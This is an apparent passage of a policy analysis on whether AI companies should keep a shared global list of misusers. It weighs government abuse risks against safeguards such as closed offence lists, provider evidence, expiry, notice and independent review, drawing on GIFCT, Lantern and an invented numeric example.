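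Governments already ask AI companies for data about their users. OpenAI reported 71 official requests for user data in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025, and 794 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received far fewer. In the table, "content" means material such as prompts and the model's answers.

| | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
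| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

User growth probably explains part of the elevenfold rise in data requests at OpenAI. The totals do not show whether requests were for murder inquiries or for pursuing critics, and they do not include requests to exclude someone.

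Companies do not always hand over data when governments ask. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) allows disclosure only in an emergency or in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms. This gives the company grounds to refuse a repressive government. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and seven of the 20 others. The remaining requests were not necessarily refused, because a company may have had no data to give. In the United States, investigators seem to accept that they need a judge's approval to obtain prompts. Stanford CIS (2026) describes an FBI warrant for a suspect's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a further sign that federal policy is to get a warrant.

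Informal pressure is much harder to trace. Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* lists informal influence as one of five ways governments shape AI; others include formal rules, investment and procurement. In summer 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise it on content moderation, filed freedom of information requests in five countries, asking how the authorities press AI companies to hand over users' prompts or change chatbots' answers. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, by board member Asare-Kyei (2026), reports that the authorities declined every request. The refusals do not prove that the authorities are hiding anything improper. But if a government privately asked a company to drop a particular user, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

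### Whether AI companies would behave like banks

Banks drop customers over weak accusations because regulators fine them for keeping a criminal but not for losing an innocent customer. AI companies also have a financial reason to drop customers rather than investigate, because a single subscriber brings in little money and a careful review costs a lot. A company that bans millions of accounts in six months cannot investigate each one. But AI companies do not yet face penalties like those for banks that miss a money launderer.

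AI companies are under growing pressure to act on warning signs. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations several times in June 2025, and the company banned the account without telling the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. After the attack, Canada's AI minister demanded details of AI platforms' safety protocols. OpenAI told the government that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, according to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline, so it is unclear how far the number has risen. A lawsuit in California alleges that OpenAI should have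 alerted the police to warning signs in a user's chats, according to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026).

Canada's Bill C-34 does not require such reports. Geist (2026), who had argued against a duty to report, explains that companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, if they have any, and how often they do so. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that companies will be overcautious anyway, because their obligations are unclear and the penalties can reach 3 percent of global revenue. CIGI predicts that a legal duty to report threats would also make companies overcautious. Both predictions are about informing the police, but companies would have a similar incentive to cut people off, because the company would bear the consequences of missing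 a dangerous user, while an innocent user would bear those of a false alarm.

AI companies also have reasons to resist cutting off listed customers, and banks mostly lack these reasons. Software developers complain loudly in public when they lose access, and many can move to a competitor the same day. OpenAI reinstated log4j after a public row, though a less well-known user might have waited much longer. An AI company can also keep a listed person as a customer and withhold only the riskiest capabilities, whereas a bank that distrusts someone has fewer options short of closing the account.

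The companies' record of withholding data from governments is less reassuring than it looks. A lawyer can read a subpoena and object to it, but software would probably match users against a list, much as it does at banks. The risk of breaking the law led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone in June 2026. AI companies would probably over-comply if a government could punish them for serving someone on the list. Their behaviour would be much harder to predict if the list were voluntary.

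### Which lists the argument covers

All four premises hold for a list if any government can add names without proving its claims and providers are penalized for serving the people named. Such a list would have Interpol's open membership, and providers would fear penalties as banks fear fines. Governments that abuse the existing systems would probably abuse this one too. Nobody can say how many entries would be false, because the rate is unknown even for Interpol.

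The argument largely fails for a list run by a few companies that include only conduct from their own records and are free to disregard one another's entries. A repressive government could not submit names, and the companies could check the names on the list. Such a government might still frame someone, but the main evidence for this is one user's reports about social media. The companies' home governments could plausibly also pressure them in private, but this is nearly impossible to measure at present.

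A global list that required a provider's records for every name would keep off people like Alexander Nevzorov, whom Russia listed after he posted a link to payment details. It would give much less protection to the developer of a censorship-circumvention tool, because the records would show that the developer did what the government alleged, and the dispute would be over whether that was misuse.

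The older systems are also an imperfect guide. Compliance databases copy terrorist lists and wanted notices, so the three are not independent evidence, and researchers have studied them closely partly because governments abused them. RUSI's researchers found no abuse of the Egmont Group's network, so other arrangements may have a better record. The comparison justifies high confidence that some governments would try to get exiles onto a global AI list, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting how often they would succeed if the hub could see what the accused person had done.

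## Which safeguards a global AI misuse list could include

The founders of a global AI misuse list could write rules that make the list harder to capture. Nobody has built such a list, so the drawbacks of those rules are partly guesswork. But technology companies already share databases on terrorist content and child sexual abuse, and Dutch banks and insurers share a register of suspected fraudsters. These systems give some idea of what is practical.

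### A closed list of offences

The founders could limit the list to a few offences, such as seeking help to make a biological weapon or to break into computers without the owner's permission. The hub would refuse submissions for anything else, including "extremism" and "false information". Enforcing this limit would take little work, because a clerk can see whether a submission names a permitted offence. Governments that prosecute critics for extremism would resist it. Democracies might also want to add offences, such as fraud or election interference, and each proposal would sound reasonable.

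The offences would need tight definitions. The consultancy BSR assessed the human rights risks of Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange information about child sexual exploitation online. BSR expected more harm from mistakes over grooming and sexual blackmail than over abuse images, which are more clearly defined. Misuse is similarly easier to define for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because few people outside specialist laboratories have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more contagious, while many security professionals write attack code as part of their job. The definition of a cyberattack should therefore require unauthorised access to someone else's system and explicitly exclude getting around censorship, although China would be unlikely to accept that exception.

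### The terrorist-content database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that began with four members in 2017, had to define terrorist content in a way competing companies could all accept. It had 39 members by the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic joined that year, and X, a founding member, left. A member that finds terrorist material can add its hash, a digital fingerprint, to a shared database. Other members can check uploads against that hash, but a match does not automatically remove the content, and members do not share user data.

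GIFCT (2021) explains that the founders admitted only material from people and groups on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list because governments disagree about what terrorism is. This kept out material from anyone whom only one government had listed, such as the Emirati exiles in Britain. But the database also excluded the manifestos of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, because neither man was on the UN list and the database took only images and videos. Many people BSR consulted thought the narrow scope reflected a wider bias towards pursuing Islamist extremists over white supremacists. An article published by GNET (2021), GIFCT's own research arm, objected that the UN definition misses groups that promote violence but have not yet committed any.

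GIFCT has since widened the database to include footage filmed by attackers, manifestos and branded propaganda, and it no longer follows any single government's list. About 92 percent of its 2.4 million hashes are now labelled by behaviour. Roughly three quarters of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2 percent are for imminent, credible threats. Deciding what glorifies terrorism takes more judgement than checking whether a group is on a list, so the change reduced one kind of bias but allowed other mistakes.

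GIFCT's advice about national terrorist lists would be useful to an AI hub. Its *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists* acknowledges that some governments list their critics, and recommends that companies favour lists with published criteria and compare several of them. It also notes that Iran designated the American military as terrorist in 2020, after the United States had designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An AI hub that accepted national designations as proof would bring such disputes into its own list.

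Companies rarely check one another's entries in GIFCT's hash database. Members can say whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback by the end of 2025. WITNESS (2020) and 14 other organisations complained that companies were using the database more and more "without either transparency or remedy for improper removals". BSR later said that GIFCT's consultations and detailed reports had won it more trust. An AI list that named people would need much better checking than a hash database, because a mistaken entry could cut a person off from all the strongest models rather than affect a piece of content.

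### Evidence from a provider's own system

The founders could require each submission to include records from a provider's own service, and require an employee to read those records first. Lantern has a similar rule. The Tech Coalition, the industry group that runs Lantern, says in its *Lantern transparency report 2025* that a company must review a case by hand before sharing it. Companies that receive the information must also review it themselves, and may act only if they find a breach of their own policies.

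Manual review would limit the size of the list. Lantern's members shared 983,602 pieces of information in 2025. Most were web addresses and hashes, and only 6,941, under 1%, were account details. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and spending an hour on each would have taken about 11,400 full-time reviewers. Providers could therefore submit only their most serious cases, which would be a good thing.

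Governments would resist this rule because they could no longer submit a name on their own. Police who caught someone writing malware with an open-weight model at home could prosecute that person but could not add them to the list. Intelligence agencies would also object that some of their best evidence comes from elsewhere.

Even good records may not identify the person behind an account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected to the Uyghurs. OpenAI banned the user, but could determine only that they were likely connected to a government entity, and could not confirm whether a government entity had used such a tool. An entry should describe the account and what its user requested. The hub should add a person's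 name only when the provider has good evidence of who was using the account. This would also help an exile whom somebody had impersonated.

### Agreement between independent submitters

The list could require two providers to submit the same person independently, so that anyone trying to frame an exile would have to fool both. If each provider wrongly flagged one user in a thousand and their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only one in a million of the users they share. But their mistakes would often coincide, because the same legitimate malware research can trigger every provider's detection software. Two providers might also act on the same police tip. The hub would have to check that each provider had its own evidence.

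This rule would defeat much of the list's purpose, because everyone would have to wait for a second company to catch the person too. As a compromise, one company's submission could prompt others to check their own records, with restrictions imposed everywhere only after a second independent finding. Security agencies would still object to the delay. If governments could submit names too, the hub should require support from states that are not allies, though governments with little support outside their own bloc would dislike this.

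### Screening by the source's record

The hub could examine submissions more closely when they come from sources whose earlier flags proved unreliable, as Interpol does with some of its members. Theodika's *The missing human rights layer in global financial compliance* describes a similar tool for banks, a dashboard that assesses whether a foreign terrorist listing is politically motivated. The dashboard focuses on listings that the EU has not adopted, such as some from Russia and Belarus. Theodika has a commercial interest in the tool and offers an illustrative case rather than results, so it is hard to judge how well the tool works.

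An AI hub could build its own ratings by auditing a random sample of each source's flags. It would have to check every flag from a new source until it had audited enough to rate that source. Governments with poor ratings would resist, and diplomats from other countries might prefer not to defend the ratings. Companies should also receive ratings, since they make mistakes and have commercial reasons to exclude some users.

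### Automatic expiry

An entry could lapse after a year or two unless the source submitted new evidence. Expiry takes little effort, and it is the only safeguard that reliably helps people who never learn that they are listed. Tech Against Terrorism notes that Australia and New Zealand already review terrorist designations every three years. Lantern's members must delete information on a fixed schedule.

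A patient attacker could wait for an entry to expire, so the founders might allow longer terms for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Companies and security agencies would understandably resist short terms, since they would get the blame if somebody attacked a hospital the week after an entry expired. Fear of blame would also tempt them to renew everything, so a renewal should require as much evidence as a new submission.

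### Notice and secrecy

A listed person should learn which offence they are accused of, which service they allegedly misused and roughly when. This would also alert real attackers, who might destroy evidence or work out how they were detected. The hub could reduce the second risk by describing the conduct but not how the company detected it.

Police would want to delay notifying people on the list during an investigation. They should have to identify a particular investigation to an outside reviewer, who could allow a delay of, say, 90 days and extend it once. An indefinite delay would let a government keep a critic on the list without the critic ever finding out. A fixed limit would sometimes spoil a long investigation, so police forces would resist it.

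The Dutch register of suspected fraudsters is a useful comparison because it lists people. DutchNews.nl's *Banks and insurers can share personal details to prevent fraud* (2021) reports that the privacy regulator allowed more than 160 financial institutions to share suspects' details under strict conditions. Under the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Protocol Incidentenwaarschuwingssysteem Financiële Instellingen* (2021), people must be able to tell who is responsible for their data, so they know where to send questions or requests. The regulator nonetheless warned, according to Privacy Web's *Vergunning voor financiële instellingen om info over fraude te delen*, that people can end up "on the wrong list", as happened in the Dutch benefits scandal, when the tax authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud.

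### An outside reviewer

The reviewer should be able to read the provider's records, question the source and order the hub to remove an entry by a deadline. Lantern leaves appeals to the participating companies, and only the company that shared information can delete it. That may work when companies act in good faith, but it would not help someone a hostile government had listed.

Companies would resist sharing their records, which could reveal how they detect misuse. Confidentiality rules could address most of that concern. Governments would be harder to satisfy, since some would want to rely on intelligence that no outsider could read. The list's founders should refuse to add anyone on the basis of such intelligence, even though refusing would keep some dangerous people off the list.

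The reviewer would also need money and lawyers. A fee for each submission could pay for both, and would give the states and companies that submit names a small reason to submit fewer. Those states and companies should not choose the reviewer.

### Deletion of copies

The simplest way to avoid having to delete copies of the list is not to distribute them. A provider could instead ask the hub about one account at a time, so that a removal would take effect at the next check. The hub would also have a log of which providers had asked about each person, so it could tell them to reverse any restrictions after a removal. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises a discussion of shared databases, lists a ban on bulk downloads as a possible safeguard.

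This design creates a new danger because the hub would learn which AI services people use. It would have to delete its logs once it no longer needed them to correct mistakes. Providers might object to revealing their customers to a body that their competitors help to run, and a technical failure at the hub could delay new accounts everywhere.

The rules should also bar providers from sharing entries with banks, employers or compliance databases. But an agreement between AI companies could not bind other companies that obtained a leaked copy of the list.

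### Published counts and suspension

The hub could publish how many flags each source submitted, how many the hub refused, and how many failed an audit or were successfully challenged in a complaint. This would take little work, but governments would resist being named, as Interpol's members have resisted it. Participants in the discussion summarised by the Global Network Initiative wanted reports to explain how a database handles errors and when it accepts requests from governments, because totals alone reveal too little.

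Suspension would give sources a reason to care about the figures. The rules might bar a source from submitting names for a year if more than 5 percent of its audited flags were abusive, though this would mean missing some real attackers. The founders would have to agree on the threshold before anyone knew which sources it would affect, and it should apply to companies too. Thirty of Lantern's 31 members completed the programme's training and annual review in 2025, and the other had joined in late December, but a member can complete a review and still submit inaccurate information.

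### An invented example

Suppose sources submit 10,000 flags a year, and 600 of them are abusive. Screening stops 70 percent of the abusive flags, so 180 get through. It also wrongly stops 2 percent of the 9,400 sound flags, which is 188. If a fifth of the 180 wrongly listed people complain and 60 percent of them win, about 22 get off the list and 158 stay on it. These numbers are all invented, but they show which safeguards matter most. The calculation is:

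abusive flags left = abusive submissions × (1 − share that screening stops) × (1 − share who complain × share who win)

Each row of the table changes only the assumptions named in it.

| Assumption | Abusive flags left |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 158 |
| 90% of complaints succeed | 148 |
| Half of the people complain | 126 |
| Everyone complains | 72 |
| Screening stops only 50% | 264 |
| Screening stops 90% | 53 |
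| Offence and evidence rules halve abusive submissions | 79 |
| Those rules halve submissions and half of the people complain | 63 |

A better reviewer makes little difference if few people complain. Raising the success rate of complaints from 60 to 90 percent frees only 11 more people, while raising the share of people who complain from a fifth to a half frees 32 more. This is a strong argument for notifying people when they are listed, because they cannot contest an entry they do not know about.

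Improving screening from 70 to 90 percent would remove more abusive flags than any other single change in the table. But stricter screeners would probably also refuse more of the sound flags. If they wrongly stopped 10 percent of these, the list would miss 940 real misusers. The evidence rule has a similar drawback, since it excludes people who misuse open-weight models at home. Whether these omissions are acceptable depends on who is missed. One person who was close to making a biological weapon could do more harm than all the abusive flags together, while hundreds of petty fraudsters might do little.

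People who were rightly flagged will also complain. If a fifth of them did, the reviewer would receive about 1,840 complaints from them and only 36 from people who were wrongly listed. The reviewer would have to handle nearly 1,900 cases a year to clear 22 people, which helps explain why relying on review alone is so expensive.

The figure of 158 also covers only one year's flags. If entries never expired, nearly 1,600 people would be wrongly listed after ten years. If entries expired after two years and nobody renewed them, a little over 300 people would be wrongly listed at any time.

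All these results assume that governments do not change their behaviour. A government that lost most of its abusive flags to screening could send twice as many. If every abusive source did this, 317 abusive flags would remain instead of 158. Suspension would make sending more flags riskier, though the government could still ask a friendly state to submit the names.

### Speed and anonymity

An attack may already be under way before checks are finished, so in urgent cases the hub could allow temporary restrictions that expire after a few days unless the reviewer confirms them. These restrictions should affect only the capabilities in question, such as writing attack code, so that a translator listed by mistake could keep working. A government could still report false emergencies to disrupt a critic's work before an election, so the hub should count unconfirmed emergencies against the source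 that reported them.

The conflict over anonymity is harder to resolve. A listed person could open another account unless AI companies check identities, but those checks would require exiles to trust the companies with theirs. BSR warned that governments might obtain Lantern's information by pressuring individual companies, even though the Tech Coalition did not plan to deal with governments directly. An AI list would have the same weakness, and the companies would hold more information about more people.

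Providers could require identification and check the list only for the most dangerous capabilities. An exile could then use an ordinary chatbot without giving a name. People intent on misuse could do the same, so the ordinary models would need strong safeguards of their own. People who build tools to get around censorship might still need the restricted capabilities, and they would have to decide whether access was worth the risk of being identified.

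### Sharing methods instead of names

Companies could share how people misuse AI without sharing who did it. They could exchange prompts that defeat safeguards, samples of malware, or descriptions of how attackers divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange some of this material. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposal that companies share data about incidents. Companies that volunteered damaging details would have no special legal protection.

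A global list could record methods of attack instead of people. Methods are easier to check than accusations, because another provider can try a prompt on its own models and see whether it defeats their safeguards. A mistaken entry might block some legitimate requests, but it would not follow one person from company to company. Governments could still misuse the list by submitting the pattern of a censorship-circumvention tool as a "method of attack", so someone would have to review the patterns for such abuse.

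Sharing methods would be less effective against someone who keeps changing method, or who asks each of several companies for one part of a weapon. Each request might look harmless, and only someone who could connect the accounts would see the plan. One of Lantern's cases shows how useful account information can be. After Meta investigated a network suspected of abusing children, it shared details that helped the payments company Block find 18 connected Cash App accounts. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been difficult to connect with child abuse without that information.

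Lantern's members reported acting against at least 31,504 more accounts in 2025 with the programme's help. That number covers every kind of information, including hashes and web addresses, so it does not show how much the account details contributed. It also does not show how many of the decisions were correct.

Legal uncertainty limits both approaches. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies were unsure how much American competition law allowed them to share, even about rivals copying their models. Governments could clarify the law on sharing technical information without also permitting a register of people.

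### The case against any shared list of names

Opponents can argue that even a well-designed list would not stay well designed. GIFCT's database began with UN-listed groups and expanded to other attackers' videos and then to manifestos. Lantern began with technology companies and now admits financial institutions. There were good reasons for these changes and none is evidence of capture, but they suggest that people find new uses for a successful database. A future majority of members could also weaken the reviewer, as Interpol's members did when they restricted its Commission's access to messages.

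Receivers may also stop exercising independent judgement. BSR warned that legal pressure could lead Lantern's members to act automatically on the information they receive, even though they are required to review it. A government could put the same pressure on members of a supposedly voluntary AI list by fining one for serving a listed person.

A list would work best against people who depend on the leading companies' models because they cannot run their own. Those companies can already ban the people they catch and report an apparent plan for mass killing to the police. The police can search a home, but must usually justify the search to a judge.

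The best argument for a list is that some harms are too serious to leave to each company separately. One participant in the discussion that Global Network Initiative summarises argued that refusing to share information probably creates larger human rights risks than sharing it, particularly for children and victims of violence. Opponents of a list have to accept that someone whom one company bans for trying to make a pathogen could move to another company before the police act, or could live in a country whose police do nothing.

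That reply justifies warning other companies about a few exceptional people, but it does not require a permanent global register. When the suspected abuser is a child, Lantern requires companies to take extra care to verify the need for sharing and to send the information only to the company directly concerned. An AI company could similarly warn a competitor when it had strong evidence that a person seeking a biological weapon was using that competitor's model. Both companies would keep a record for an outside auditor, and the warning would expire. This procedure would miss anyone whose next provider was unknown, but no government could submit a name, and there would be no central list to capture.
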